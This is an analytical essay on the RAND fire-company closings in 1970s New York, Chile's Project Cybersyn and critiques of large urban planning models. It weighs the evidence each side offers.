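Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973, became the models' best-known critics. By 1978 they had concluded that the closings had triggered an epidemic of building fires. *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Wallace and Wallace, 1980) appeared in *Management Science*, which had published much of the modeling work. It attacked that work and questioned the professional competence of the people behind it.

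They first object, like Thomson, that the models picked companies to close by comparing response times, which counted against areas where the city had put companies close together because of the fire risk. They also think the seven hazard classes RAND used to compare neighbourhoods were far too coarse. Riverdale, Astoria and East Flatbush shared one class despite different housing and population densities, and averages over such large regions concealed the blocks with the most fires.

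They also objected to the travel-time data. Of the 15 units that timed their runs, 11 were in Manhattan below 14th Street and none was in the Bronx. Wolfe replies that the busiest companies had no time for the extra work, and that the Bronx had its own simulation. The first reason is understandable, but without the busiest companies, the analysts had the fewest measurements where an error would matter most.

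The central claim is that fire damage spreads by contagion. A fire damages a building, tenants leave, the landlord stops repairs, and the empty building becomes a hazard to its neighbours. The Wallaces cite research from Philadelphia in which abandoned houses first appeared in small, scattered groups that then grew. If fires spread like this, a small loss of fire protection can have a large effect. Suppose 100 buildings in a district burn for unrelated reasons, and every ten burnt buildings lead to five more fires. The total, including each round of further fires, is 200. If slower fire companies raise the rate from 5 to 5.5 further fires, the total is about 222. But if every ten burnt buildings already lead to nine more fires, the total is 1,000, and an increase from 9 to 9.5 doubles it to 2,000.

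The RAND models did not include this feedback, so they were misspecified if contagion was strong. Nobody knows how strong it was. The 28 per cent rise across the Bronx was much smaller than a doubling, though a few districts could have come close to one.

The Wallaces compared the places that lost companies or had crews reduced with fire records from before and after the cuts. They found that most of the lost companies came from areas with many fires. This part of their case is strong, and Wolfe partly agrees, arguing that those areas had the densest coverage to reallocate. It is harder to show that the closings caused the later increase, because fires in these neighbourhoods were already rising and might have kept rising anyway. The Wallaces themselves date the start of the contagion to 1968, when the city was adding companies, so the closings could have worsened the epidemic but cannot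 have started it.

The Wallaces then studied what happened to the people who lost their homes. They argue that the fires broke up communities and pushed families into other crowded neighbourhoods, spreading disease and crime across the region. Each link is plausible, but several steps separate the fire-company closings from the illness, and poverty affects every step.

*Medical Emergencies and Large Fires*, a later study by Wallace and Wallace, has a related difficulty. It uses the Department's dispatch records for 2005 to 2020 to test whether medical calls tie up fire companies and let fires grow. It counts a fire as large if dispatchers sent at least six engines. Differences in the number of medical calls accounted statistically for 48 per cent of the year-to-year variation in large fires in the Bronx and 26 per cent in Manhattan. But each borough has only sixteen yearly totals, and both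 medical calls and large fires rose over the period, so anything else that rose would also appear related to large fires. The number of units sent to building fires showed no relationship with medical calls until Wallace and Wallace divided the years into clusters they had seen on a graph.

### How officials chose

The journalist Joe Flood gives a more political account in *The Fires* (2010), the book Wolfe set out to rebut. In an interview quoted in *Not So Fun City* (Casari, 2011), he says the models let the city save money by "focusing budget cuts in politically weak areas" while supposedly losing little protection. He argues that O'Hagan used the models when they suited him and protected firehouses in powerful neighbourhoods.

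Many of the closings Flood criticises involved "second sections", extra companies that shared a firehouse with an overworked one. The Department created twelve between 1967 and 1970, six of them in the Bronx, and disbanded or moved ten in 1972 and 1974. The first, Engine 85, was added to relieve Engine 82 in the South Bronx, but a year later the two were the busiest engines in the city. Dispatchers were using the extra engine to bring responses up to full strength, often at rubbish fires and false alarms, as in RAND's simulation of added companies. Flood replies that Engine 85 also fought real fires.

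A second section looks dispensable if planners consider only distance, because another engine is stationed in the same firehouse. Its value depends on how often that other engine is out. If each of two engines is free 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, at least one is free 84 per cent of the time. If one is removed, the other is free at most 60 per cent of the time, and probably less because it has more work. RAND's formulas allowed for busy companies on average, but the Wallaces' objection to averages is strongest for firehouses like these.

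Flood's measure is also crude. He reports that Engine 46 went to 40 per cent more fires in the year its second section left. His count treats rubbish fires and tenement fires alike, and in 1969 the city had nearly as many rubbish fires as building fires. Wolfe adds that five of the twelve units he cites moved instead of closing. One ladder company was reorganised under a new number at the same address.

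The evidence that O'Hagan manipulated the models is thin. Flood quotes an aide who recalled that when O'Hagan disliked a result, he would make the analysts "run it again and check". Wolfe answers that running a simulation repeatedly with different assumptions is normal practice. That is true, but the practice becomes political capture if the reruns stop only when the answer is convenient. A log of the runs and the reasons for each could settle the matter, but Flood's account doesn't include one.

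Flood and Wolfe also disagree about the July 1975 closings. Flood writes that the city closed 26 companies and reopened 13 of the politically stronger ones within a week. Wolfe lists 21 closed companies, only one of them in the Bronx, all reopened within 17 days. If she is right, the reopenings show little favouritism. She also cites a Queens firehouse that closed in 1972 despite an assemblyman's protest. But this is a single case, and Green and Kolesar, who have no reason to exaggerate the point, concede that some considerations behind the closings were "overtly political".

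Firefighters may have distorted the data too. *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts*, a review of Flood's book by a graduate of RAND's graduate school, describes his interviews with men who had timed their runs. Some reported slow times, hoping to get more resources, and others reported fast times because they feared punishment. The reviewer asks whether accurate times would have changed any of the closings. Flood does not establish whether they would have.

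### The modellers' defence

The modellers regard the project as a success. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, looks for the technical and other factors behind its "high impact". Green and Kolesar argue that the city had to save money and that the models helped it choose less harmful cuts than it might have otherwise. This defence is reasonable for the 1974 and 1975 work, since closing companies without analysis could easily have been worse. It is weaker for 1972 if the analysis helped persuade officials that closing companies was acceptable at all.

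Residents and the firefighters' union challenged the closings in court, and Green and Kolesar credit the analysis with helping to defeat the challenges. But according to Wolfe, the two federal cases ended without a ruling on whether the closings were discriminatory. In 1972 and again in 1974, a judge refused to halt the closings while the plaintiffs tried to prove racial discrimination, and both suits then lapsed and ended by agreement.

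Wolfe also cites the death rate, which fell from 6.1 deaths per thousand building fires in 1958 to 1971 to 5.4 in 1972 to 1978. This is some evidence that individual fires did not become much deadlier. But the Wallaces claim that the closings increased the number of fires, and in that case the closings could have caused more deaths even as deaths per fire fell. The total number of deaths supports the defence better, because it stayed below its 1970 peak in 1975 and 1976, although people were also leaving the most dangerous buildings.

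### Arson, abandonment and planned shrinkage

Owners were abandoning buildings before any of the closings. A New York newspaper reported on the extent of the problem in 1970, and Casari describes a *Newsweek* column from February 1972 about a Bronx apartment house whose owner had abandoned it. In a March 1970 report, Charles Kirby, the deputy chief in charge of the South Bronx, warned that fires would increase. He thought the recently added companies would handle much of the increase, giving the city time to improve housing and sanitation. His report supports both sides, since he blamed social conditions for the fires but also thought the extra companies mattered.

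Arson is harder to measure. Flood puts it below 7 per cent of fires even in the late 1970s. Fire marshals confirmed between 3,600 and 4,600 cases a year from 1972 to 1977, and 3,600 is about 7 per cent of the building fires in 1977. But they investigated only some fires, and in 1977 a senior chief, Francis Cruthers, estimated the true share at 25 to 40 per cent. Flood thinks the official rates for 1972 to 1976 are too low, because the city had cut the number of marshals. Even if the highest estimate is right, the closings could still be to blame, since a fire company's delay matters just as much when the fire was set deliberately.

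Earlier slum clearance had left some neighbourhoods partly empty, and budget cuts may have reduced safety inspections. Flood accuses O'Hagan of cutting inspections and repairs. Wolfe points to thousands of equipment repairs each year but gives no comparable figures for inspections, so the effect of any cut in inspections is plausible but unmeasured. New street alarm boxes that let callers speak to a dispatcher are another possible cause. If nobody spoke, dispatchers sent one engine, and later they sent none at busy times. Most silent calls were false alarms, but Flood reports that a deaf and mute child died in East Harlem after a silent call brought no help.

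The most serious accusation is that officials wanted these neighbourhoods to empty. Roger Starr, Beame's housing commissioner, proposed speeding up the loss of population in declining areas and then cutting their services, which was called "planned shrinkage". In a 1976 magazine article that Casari quotes, Starr wrote that the city could accept a smaller population and "cut back on city services accordingly".

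That was after most of the closings, but the Wallaces argue that the policy had begun earlier. They cite a 1969 plan in which the city marked the South Bronx for industry and expected tenants to vacate most of its homes within five years. They also cite a January 1970 memo on "benign neglect" by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. Moynihan used New York alarm figures from RAND's analysts and implied that residents had set many of the fires. These documents show that some officials saw an opportunity in the area's decline or blamed its residents, but not that anyone closed a fire company to clear land. Wolfe adds that the South Bronx was not redeveloped for some thirty years, which would be strange if developers had arranged the fires.

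### Evidence that could separate the causes

If the closings mattered, fires near a closed company should have grown larger before help arrived, especially when the next-nearest company was out. Abandonment and arson would have increased the number of fires regardless of which engine was free. Researchers could therefore compare neighbourhoods with similar housing, poverty and earlier fire trends, only some of which lost a company. In a memo from 1972 or 1973 that Wallace and Wallace describe, the RAND analyst Ed Ignall proposed relating property damage to response distance in fire records from 1968 to 1971. Researchers could use similar records from 1973 to 1977 to test the effect of the closings. They would also need to separate this effect from that of smaller crews, since only the closings came from the models.

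Fires fell sharply after 1976, although by the Wallaces' account the companies closed in 1972 and 1974 never reopened. The closings may have had little effect on the fires, or few crowded old buildings may have been left to burn.

The closings probably made some fires worse, because the models underestimated the harm of losing a company in the busiest areas. Nobody has shown how many homes or lives were lost as a result. The evidence falls well short of supporting either the claim that a computer formula burned down the Bronx or the modellers' confidence that the cuts did no serious harm.

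### Later uses, New Haven and Trenton

New York continued to use the models. On 11 September 2001, more than 200 fire companies, about half the city's total, went to the World Trade Center. Dispatchers used a RAND algorithm to help move several dozen others to fill the gaps, and Green and Kolesar report that the rest of the city stayed adequately protected. The city also used the firehouse-siting model when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses in 2003. The model could originally give more weight to places with more alarms, but by then nobody at the Department understood the old code well enough to restore that feature, so staff adjusted the results by hand. Thomson found that 21 of 26 companies closed in 2003 or proposed for closure in 2011 were in or beside the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

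Other cities also adopted the models. Chaiken (1977), in *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, tracked six of them for 18 months. No agency acquired one of the models, while 39 agencies acquired another. More than half of the agencies that acquired a model used it, and for all but one model, nearly all users changed their operations as a result. These figures measure the models' influence but not whether the changes improved service.

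New Haven, Connecticut, is a better example of success. In 1990 the city asked Arthur Swersey, a veteran of the New York project, whether it could close a fire company. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, 1993) describes how the siting model identified Engine 9 as the company to close. Closing it would have saved about $750,000 a year and delayed the first engine by about 45 seconds at roughly two serious fires a year. The model assumed that every company was always available, which was nearly true in New Haven, where the busiest company was out only 4.5 per cent of the time, but would have been badly wrong in the South Bronx.

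The fire chief, Earl Geyer, suggested cutting a medical unit and a special fire unit instead, which led the analysts to examine the medical service. Its four units handled over 16,000 calls a year, compared with about 260 building fires, but each was busy only 15 per cent of the time. The medics were also trained firefighters. The analysts proposed pairing medical units with fire companies so the same people could answer either kind of call.

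The city adopted the plan in September 1991, with three paired units and two outlying engines that also answered medical calls. It saved $1.4 million a year, about a tenth of the firefighting budget, through retirements instead of layoffs. The team that designed the plan estimated from a model that average travel time to the most urgent medical calls fell from 2.96 to 2.66 minutes, and by more than two minutes in some outlying districts. Fire protection got slightly worse, since some trucks would leave with three firefighters when the medics were out. The team's estimates do not include survival rates, but the trade was sensible because nearly 600 of the medical calls involved heart emergencies, while the city had only 29 serious fires.

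In Trenton, New Jersey, an earlier analysis had concluded that the city could improve fire protection with fewer fire companies. Swersey and his co-authors recount that the mayor gave in to political pressure in an election year and abandoned the plan at the last moment. They treat this as a good idea lost to politics. It may have been, but the improvement was only a model's prediction, and residents who stood to lose a firehouse had reason to ask for better evidence.

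## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

Salvador Allende's government in Chile was trying to run factories it had just acquired, whereas RAND's analysts in New York worked for a department with experienced managers and years of records. Allende narrowly won the presidency in 1970 and wanted to nationalize the main industries without breaking the constitution. By the end of 1971 the state controlled more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies.

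Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, a history of the project, describes how hard the state-run enterprises were to manage. Workers seized some factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in his first year had been on its takeover list. The government put officials called interventors in charge and divided the posts equally among its coalition parties, regardless of how many competent people each party had. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to obey a manager from a rival party. Economic statistics took about six months to collect.

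Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of nationalisation. As a student he had worked for the Chilean branch of a consulting firm run by Stafford Beer, a British management expert who applied cybernetics to companies. In July 1971 Flores wrote to ask how he could use Beer's ideas in the nationalised industries. Beer replied that he would give up any of his consulting contracts to take part, and he arrived in November for a fee of $500 a day.

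Beer was a natural choice, because he had spent years studying how a company can adapt quickly without its head office making every decision. He explained his plan to Allende on 12 November. Allende told him that the system must be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". But Allende said elsewhere that he favoured a centralised economy in which companies conformed to the government's planning, so the project had two aims that could easily conflict.

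### Beer's five levels

Beer's viable system model describes what an organisation needs in order to survive in a changing environment. He based it on the human nervous system, which regulates breathing and heartbeat without conscious thought. The model has five levels, shown here for an imaginary state textile company with three mills:

| Level | In the textile company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Each mill | Makes cloth and handles its own daily problems |
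| System 2 | Shared reporting and scheduling | Circulates figures and keeps the mills from getting in one another's way |
| System 3 | Director of operations | Runs the company as a whole from day to day |
| System 4 | Development office | Watches the outside world and plans ahead |
| System 5 | Interventor | Sets the company's direction and level of production |

If a loom breaks, the mill tries to repair it, and the director of operations hears about it only if output stays low for longer than an agreed time. If the director can't solve the problem either, perhaps because the spare part has to come from abroad, it goes up to Systems 4 and 5. System 2 deals with different problems, such as two workshops wanting the same raw materials, an example Vehlken (2022) gives in *Operative communication*.

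A few senior managers can't respond to everything that goes wrong in three mills, so Beer's model satisfies Ashby's law by having the mills fix most problems themselves and pass up only those they fail to fix. The model also repeats at every scale. The whole textile company is a System 1 within the textile sector committee, which is a System 1 within CORFO, and so on up to the nation.

Beer believed that every stable organisation has these five levels. This is hard to test because people can label the same organisation in different ways. Raúl Espejo, the project's operations director, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that the team struggled to decide whether a factory's quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4, and that Beer's book did not answer such questions. The model still works as a checklist. A manager could use it to notice, for example,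 that nobody was doing the job of System 4, as was the case in most Chilean state enterprises.

The model is less helpful when people disagree about what the organisation is for. Unlike the organs of a body, Chile's parties, owners and workers had rival political programmes. Beer accepted that one division's needs must sometimes give way to those of others, and he thought only the top level could settle such conflicts. How much freedom a mill had would therefore depend on the people above it.

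### The telex network

Cybersyn had four parts, and they reached very different stages.

| Part | Design | By September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between all nationalised firms and a central computer | In regular use, with figures sent once a day |
| Cyberstride | Software to detect trouble early and warn the factory first | Running, but its warnings came late |
| CHECO | Simulator for testing economic policies | Experimental |
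| Operations room | A place to make decisions using current data | Prototype with hand-drawn slides, never operational |

The government owned four mainframe computers but could spare time on only one, so Beer decided to connect the factories to it by telex, a system for sending typed messages between special terminals. In *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from her book on the subject, Medina reports that the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. This was lucky because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was restricting its credit. The team sometimes promised factory managers a free telex machine to win their support.

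Engineers visited each factory, drew a flowchart of its production and chose the few figures that mattered most, such as those for raw materials, energy and attendance. Medina puts the number at about five per factory in one account and ten to twelve in another. A hundred factories each sending ten figures a day would produce a thousand daily, so the software was supposed to discard the normal ones and pass on the rest.

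Beer called this real-time control, but the team had trouble getting managers to send their figures even once a day. Jobs on the first computer, an IBM, took more than 48 hours, so the project moved to a less busy Burroughs machine. Espejo remembers delays of a few days, which the team called "almost real time". That was a huge improvement for a minister used to six-month-old statistics. From late 1972, CORFO staff turned the telex reports into a daily summary of production, transport and shortages, and carried it to the presidential palace by hand.

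In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, accounting for half of the sector's revenue. Medina adds that these firms had joined only "to some degree". Blopig's *Project Cybersyn* (2026) says that only around twenty factories were ever fully connected, but gives no specific source. Both figures could be right if many firms had a telex machine but no finished model of their production. Blopig also partly credits Cybersyn for Chile's strong growth in 1971, but this is impossible because Beer arrived that November and the software produced its first printout the following March.

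### The simulator and the room

Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, wrote most of the CHECO simulator using software from Forrester's group, and a Chilean team checked the calculations. When the team tested it with national statistics, the results were poor. Beer and his colleagues blamed the statistics, which described different periods because some took longer to compile. They may have been right, but a misspecified model would also have produced poor results, and more current data would not have corrected it. Beer later wrote that "the model we were using" could not adequately represent the changes in economic management under Allende.

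In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds no mention in Medina's book of any official consulting the simulator. He also thinks it would have been extremely hard to connect the simulator's variables to the data arriving by telex.

The operations room became the symbol of the project. Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer, led the group that built it. Its seven chairs faced inwards and had large buttons in the armrests for changing what appeared on the screens. One display sorted problems into green, yellow and red according to how far up the hierarchy they had gone. Three data screens each had five slide projectors behind them, and each projector held eighty slides, for a total of 1,200. According to Vehlken, designers drew the charts on cardboard, coloured them in and photographed them. The screens were not connected to the computer, so the information on them could be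 no more current than the latest drawings.

The room had buttons instead of keyboards because Beer wanted workers' committees to be able to use it. He also said the buttons would eliminate "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Medina takes this as evidence that the designers expected power to stay with men and did not count clerical staff among the workers they hoped to empower. The team finished the prototype in late December 1972. Critics later complained that it had plenty of screens but no way to send decisions to anyone, and Espejo concedes that this criticism may have been fair.

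### Why a warning needs two readings

Cyberstride, the most sophisticated part of Cybersyn, took its method from a 1971 forecasting paper by the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens. Sudden changes often upset conventional forecasts because a formula that reacts quickly to real changes also reacts to temporary anomalies, while a slower formula misses both. Harrison and Stevens instead defined the possible kinds of change in advance and updated the probability of each as new figures arrived. Cyberstride's categories included a gradual trend, a sudden lasting change, and an anomaly that would soon disappear.

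In a simplified example, a mill that usually makes 100 tonnes of cloth a day reports 80 today. In the past, 75 out of every 100 drops of this size were brief, caused by something like a power cut, and the other 25 were the start of a lasting fall, caused by something like a broken machine. Both look the same on the first day, so nobody can tell from the reading of 80 alone which has happened.

On the second day, however, the chance of another low reading is only 2 per cent after a brief dip, compared with 90 per cent after the start of a lasting fall.

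| | Brief dips | Lasting falls | Probability of a lasting fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one low reading | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| Next reading is also low | 1.5 | 22.5 | 94% |
| Next reading is normal | 73.5 | 2.5 | 3% |

The general rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the fall is lasting ÷ chance if it is brief).

On the first day the two chances are equal, so the odds of a lasting fall stay at 1 to 3. A second low reading multiplies the odds by 90/2, or 45, raising them to 15 to 1. A simple alarm set at 85 tonnes would have gone off on the first day in all 100 cases, though most of those problems would have been over by the next morning.

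Waiting for a second reading is sensible if the readings arrive quickly. But if each takes three days to collect and process, the staff learn about the second low reading on the fifth day. If the fall is a lasting one, the mill has by then lost 100 tonnes of output instead of 40. The mill's manager can see the broken machine and has known about it since the first day.

Shalizi calls Cyberstride a complete flop at detecting problems before they became serious, and delays like these explain why. The output was also not very informative. He cites the writer Dan Davies, who reduced it to two messages, that all was normal or that "there's something up at the mill". These messages would have been more useful to an official deciding which of a hundred mills to telephone than to the people at the mill. The software might also have caught slow changes that a busy manager could miss, such as energy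 use that crept up over several weeks. A three-day delay would hardly matter for changes like these.

### The strike of October 1972

Cybersyn's most important test, which had little to do with its statistics, came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. At first they wanted to stop the government from creating a state trucking company. About 40,000 drivers stopped work, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. The opposition hoped to bring the economy to a halt.

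Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with twenty telex machines, and the government extended the network beyond the factories. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to learn which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were running out, and to direct about 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal. A CORFO energy official from the time told Medina in an interview that the network had made this possible.

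Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. That seems likely, but while 2,000 messages a day show heavy use, they don't show how much food or fuel officials delivered because of the network. The government had only one truck running for every 200 on strike. Shalizi points out that officials did not use Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic theory, and he thinks telegrams would have worked as well. Telegrams might have been slower, since the telex machines were already in the factories, but he is right that the strike proved the value of quick written messages and not of the software.

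The strike ended with a political compromise. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, which temporarily appeased the opposition. Shalizi thinks the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, which is a real achievement but much less than breaking the strike.

Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from it. Flores, who soon became economy minister, came to doubt that technology could do much about inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup. Beer wanted to apply cybernetics to distribution, consumption and government as a whole. The truck owners went on strike again in August 1973, and events supported Flores. The network could still show which trucks and roads were available, but it couldn't stop people from attacking the trucks, and twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

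### The missing grace period

Beer's main protection for the factories was a time limit. If Cyberstride found a problem, only the factory's interventor was supposed to know at first. The sector committee would hear about it if the factory failed to fix it in time. Engineers set the limit for each factory, and Beer called this "designing freedom". Setting the limit was a political choice, because a one-day limit would make the centre interfere constantly, while a two-month limit could leave a factory idle before anyone offered help.

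The staff did not follow this procedure. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. According to a passage from Medina's book that Shalizi quotes, the staff alerted the factory, the telex room and Espejo at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the factory was notified, but in both the staff did not wait before alerting the telex room.

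These early alerts would have made political capture easier, although nobody has shown that officials misused them. The grace period depended entirely on the staff's restraint, and a factory could not tell who else had seen its figures.

### Engineers, workers and absenteeism

The plan to involve workers also went badly. CORFO told its engineers to build the factory models with workers' committees. Medina found that the engineers often talked down to the workers or ignored them and dealt with management, and that most workers never knew the system existed. Beer then recommended that workers build the models themselves, arguing that nobody understood a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't seen a single manager motivated by the idea of a revolution in management. He said managers accepted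 the tools insofar as they made traditional management more effective.

One exception was MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, said that employees found the production figures motivating and used them to calculate bonuses for the whole group. The bonuses gave workers a reason to care about the figures but also to inflate them, as in the Soviet factories whose bonuses depended on plan indicators. Work on Cybersyn at MADEMSA stopped when Beca left.

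Cybersyn used the share of employees absent each day as a measure of "social unease", although it was a doubtful proxy for workers' mood. A manager who received this figure could use it to look for grievances, but a suspicious official could use it to look for opponents.

Shalizi raises a more basic problem, which he says Medina's book does not mention. Managers could have falsified their figures to hide trouble, exaggerate it or obtain easier targets. Cyberstride could distinguish a brief dip in production from a lasting fall, but it could not detect figures that were consistently false. If a manager produced 100 tonnes a day and always reported 85, the software would have treated 85 as normal and never sent a warning, leaving the manager 15 tonnes a day to save for a bad week or sell on the black market.

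### Cyberfolk and Beer's fears

In March 1972 Beer proposed another project, Cyberfolk, to let citizens respond to politicians. A sample of Chilean households would each have a meter with a dial they could turn to show how pleased or displeased they were with a politician speaking on television. The government or the studio would see the combined result immediately. Beer thought this would help the government respond to public demands instead of repressing them. The project got no further than a few prototypes.

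A dial conveys very little information. If the needle fell during a speech about food prices, the government couldn't tell whether viewers thought prices were too high, disbelieved the speaker or disliked the interruption to a football match. Beer also said little about how the signals would travel, and households' privacy would have depended on that. A system that recorded each dial separately would also have shown which households disliked the president.

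Much of the press thought Cybersyn was sinister. One Chilean magazine called it Mr Beer's "big brother", and another said that the government was controlling people by computer. *New Scientist* warned that, if it succeeded, Beer would have created one of the most powerful weapons in history. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert, didn't believe that the team could have built such a system in a few months with Chile's equipment, and was glad of it. Grosch judged its capabilities more accurately, because a network that took days to process a few figures per factory could not have controlled a population.

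Beer was worried as well. In April 1973 he warned that if people took the invention apart and used only some of the tools, these "could become instruments of oppression". He had reason to worry, since the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, and Chilean opposition politicians praised the design except for its emphasis on workers. Carlos Prats, the head of Chile's armed forces, was interested in using the operations room for military purposes.

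Beer's proposed safeguard was for governments to adopt the whole system, including its rules about autonomy and participation. But governments usually adopt only the parts they like. The Politburo did this in 1970, when it accepted Glushkov's computers without his economic models, and Chile's managers were doing it with Cybersyn while Beer was still there. A design that is safe only when officials accept all of it offers little protection against officials who want to control people.

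### Three verdicts

Eden Medina, who has done the most research on Cybersyn, finds much to criticise but still thinks it can guide modern uses of data. Medina draws five lessons in her essay on algorithmic regulation. The Chilean evidence for them is uneven:

| Lesson | Evidence from Chile |
|---|---|
| Governments can direct technology towards social goals | Allende's government set such goals, but most workers never heard of the system |
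| Older technology can be valuable | Telex machines from storage became the most useful part |
| Privacy helps to preserve local control | Factories sent only a few figures, largely because the equipment couldn't handle more |
| People should be able to understand and control algorithms | Beer wanted workers to model their own factories, but engineers did most of the modelling |
| Designers should think about institutions as well as machines | Managers used the new tools without changing how they managed |

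The lesson about older technology draws on something that worked, while the one about institutions draws on a failure but is no less convincing for that. The other lessons are mainly arguments from what Beer intended. Medina acknowledges this, calling the case a thought experiment as well as a historical example. Her point about privacy is still good, because designers now have to choose a limit that equipment once imposed by accident.

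Espejo considers the viable system model Cybersyn's great contribution, and thinks critics who concentrate on the technology miss this. His later career partly supports this view. He moved to Britain after the coup, developed a new version of Cyberstride called Cyberfilter, and founded a company to sell it, with Beer as chairman. Clients such as the chemical company Hoechst wanted help with their organisation more than they wanted the software. But these were large firms that could write their own software, and Espejo made his living by advising on organisation.

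In the late 1980s, Uruguayan government engineers built a system for the president's office using Cyberfilter and Harrison and Stevens's forecasting method. Espejo was impressed by the results but disappointed that the engineers had made so little use of Beer's model. The project is evidence that the monitoring software could be useful without the model.

Shalizi argues that if Allende's government had survived and completed Cybersyn, it would have had an early "dashboard", a display that tracks performance figures and sends alerts when one of them changes. A dashboard can be valuable if it measures the right things and somebody can act on them. He calls it "nonsense" to describe Cybersyn as a decentralised planning system.

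The example of the textile company shows why. If all three mills reported falling output because cotton was scarce, Cyberstride could detect the falls, but it could not calculate which mill should get the remaining cotton, or whether the cloth was worth more than whatever else the country could buy with the same foreign currency. Kantorovich's shadow prices and Lange's planning board were attempts to answer such questions. With Cybersyn, managers and officials had to work out the answers themselves, by telex if necessary. Of the three descriptions, Shalizi's is the most accurate about what the computers did. Espejo's is about an idea that Chilean industry never properly tried.

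### What the coup cut short

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina says Allende's reasons are unclear, and Shalizi suspects he mainly wanted to be closer to the telex network. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Members of the team fled CORFO with project documents. The military tried to understand the system, gave up and dismantled the room.

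Few design documents survived the coup, and much of the story comes from participants who remained proud of the work. Beer says in *Brain of the Firm* that it took him years to face his Chilean papers. He published his full personal account only in the book's second edition, and that account is the main source for his famous meeting with Allende.

Cybersyn's delays, the missing grace period and the engineers' treatment of workers were all failings that came before the coup. More time and better equipment could have shortened the delays, and the team's planned training programmes might have brought in more workers. Nobody can know whether these improvements would have happened, or whether a government in crisis would have restored the grace period once it was used to seeing every alert.

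We also cannot know how Chilean factories would have behaved if the figures they reported had carried consequences, as they did for Soviet managers. Most Chilean managers had so little at stake in Cybersyn that the team had to remind them to send any figures.

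## Why optimising a model or a target goes wrong

In May 1973, while the Cybersyn team was still reminding managers to send in their figures, the American planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", a critique of large computer models of cities. Lee wrote mainly about the land-use and transport models that American cities had commissioned in the 1960s, and he concluded that they had achieved none of their goals. For every purpose modellers gave for building one, he thought planners could either get the information more cheaply or ask a more useful question.

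He listed seven faults, which planners still call the seven sins. In *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models*, Miller (2018) responds to them in defence of newer models that simulate individual people and households.

| Fault | Lee's complaint | Miller's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model covers too much and serves too many purposes | Partial models miss important feedback |
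| Grossness | Results are too coarse for real decisions | Models can now follow individuals |
| Hungriness | The model needs enormous amounts of data | Detailed data are much easier to get |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations do not behave as their builders believe | Simulated individuals make the decisions that real ones make |
| Complicatedness | Nobody can understand all the interacting parts | Simple rules for individuals can replace complicated formulas for averages |
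| Mechanicalness | The computer's step-by-step procedure distorts the process | As for wrongheadedness |
| Expensiveness | Models cost too much to build | They cost little compared with a railway |

Miller answers Lee's criticisms of grossness and hungriness most convincingly, and his criticism of complicatedness least convincingly. A forecast that multiplies six estimates, each with a typical error of 10 per cent, has a typical error of about 25 per cent even when the errors are independent, and detailed models use many more than six estimates. Miller accepts that modellers should run a simulation many times to see how much the results vary, and that they rarely do. He also concedes that many current models still lack sound theory, which is perhaps the most important of Lee's criticisms.

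One fault Benenson (2012) lists in *The Revival of Urban Modeling* is tuning a model until its results look reasonable, which Shellard suspected Forrester of doing. Benenson advises keeping the rules simple and checking whether the results hold up under different policies. If they don't, the modellers probably don't understand the city.

Batty, himself a modeller, admits in *Models in planning* (2001) that the early effort to model cities now looks doomed. Most of the models treated a city as a system in equilibrium and calculated where homes and jobs would settle. They offered some insight into growth and new roads, but very little into segregation or decaying housing. Only two practical efforts from those years lasted, both through consulting companies. Lee's criticisms have lasted better, and Batty returned to them in *Can it Happen Again?* (2014) because of the movement for "smart cities".

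### Systems analysis in government

Many of the methods came from defence. RAND developed systems analysis in the late 1940s and early 1950s to compare the costs and risks of military decisions. *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974* (Wood, 2012) describes how systems analysis spread from the Pentagon to President Johnson's social programmes, where it appealed to liberals because it promised to "take the politics out of politics".

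California tried this in the mid-1960s, when it paid four aerospace companies about $100,000 each to study crime, transport, waste and government information. The sociologist Ida Hoos studied the projects and objected in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) that engineers who knew little about these subjects had treated them as technical systems and counted whatever was easy to count. The companies also had a commercial interest in finding that the state needed more systems analysis.

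In *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973), Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND, examined models that San Francisco and Pittsburgh had commissioned to plan urban renewal. He found that neither model had become useful for making decisions. Politicians wanted quick answers, city staff had trouble judging the technical work, and consultants had their own reputations and contracts to think about. Batty, citing Brewer, considers the biggest problem to be that the models did not fit what policy-makers wanted.

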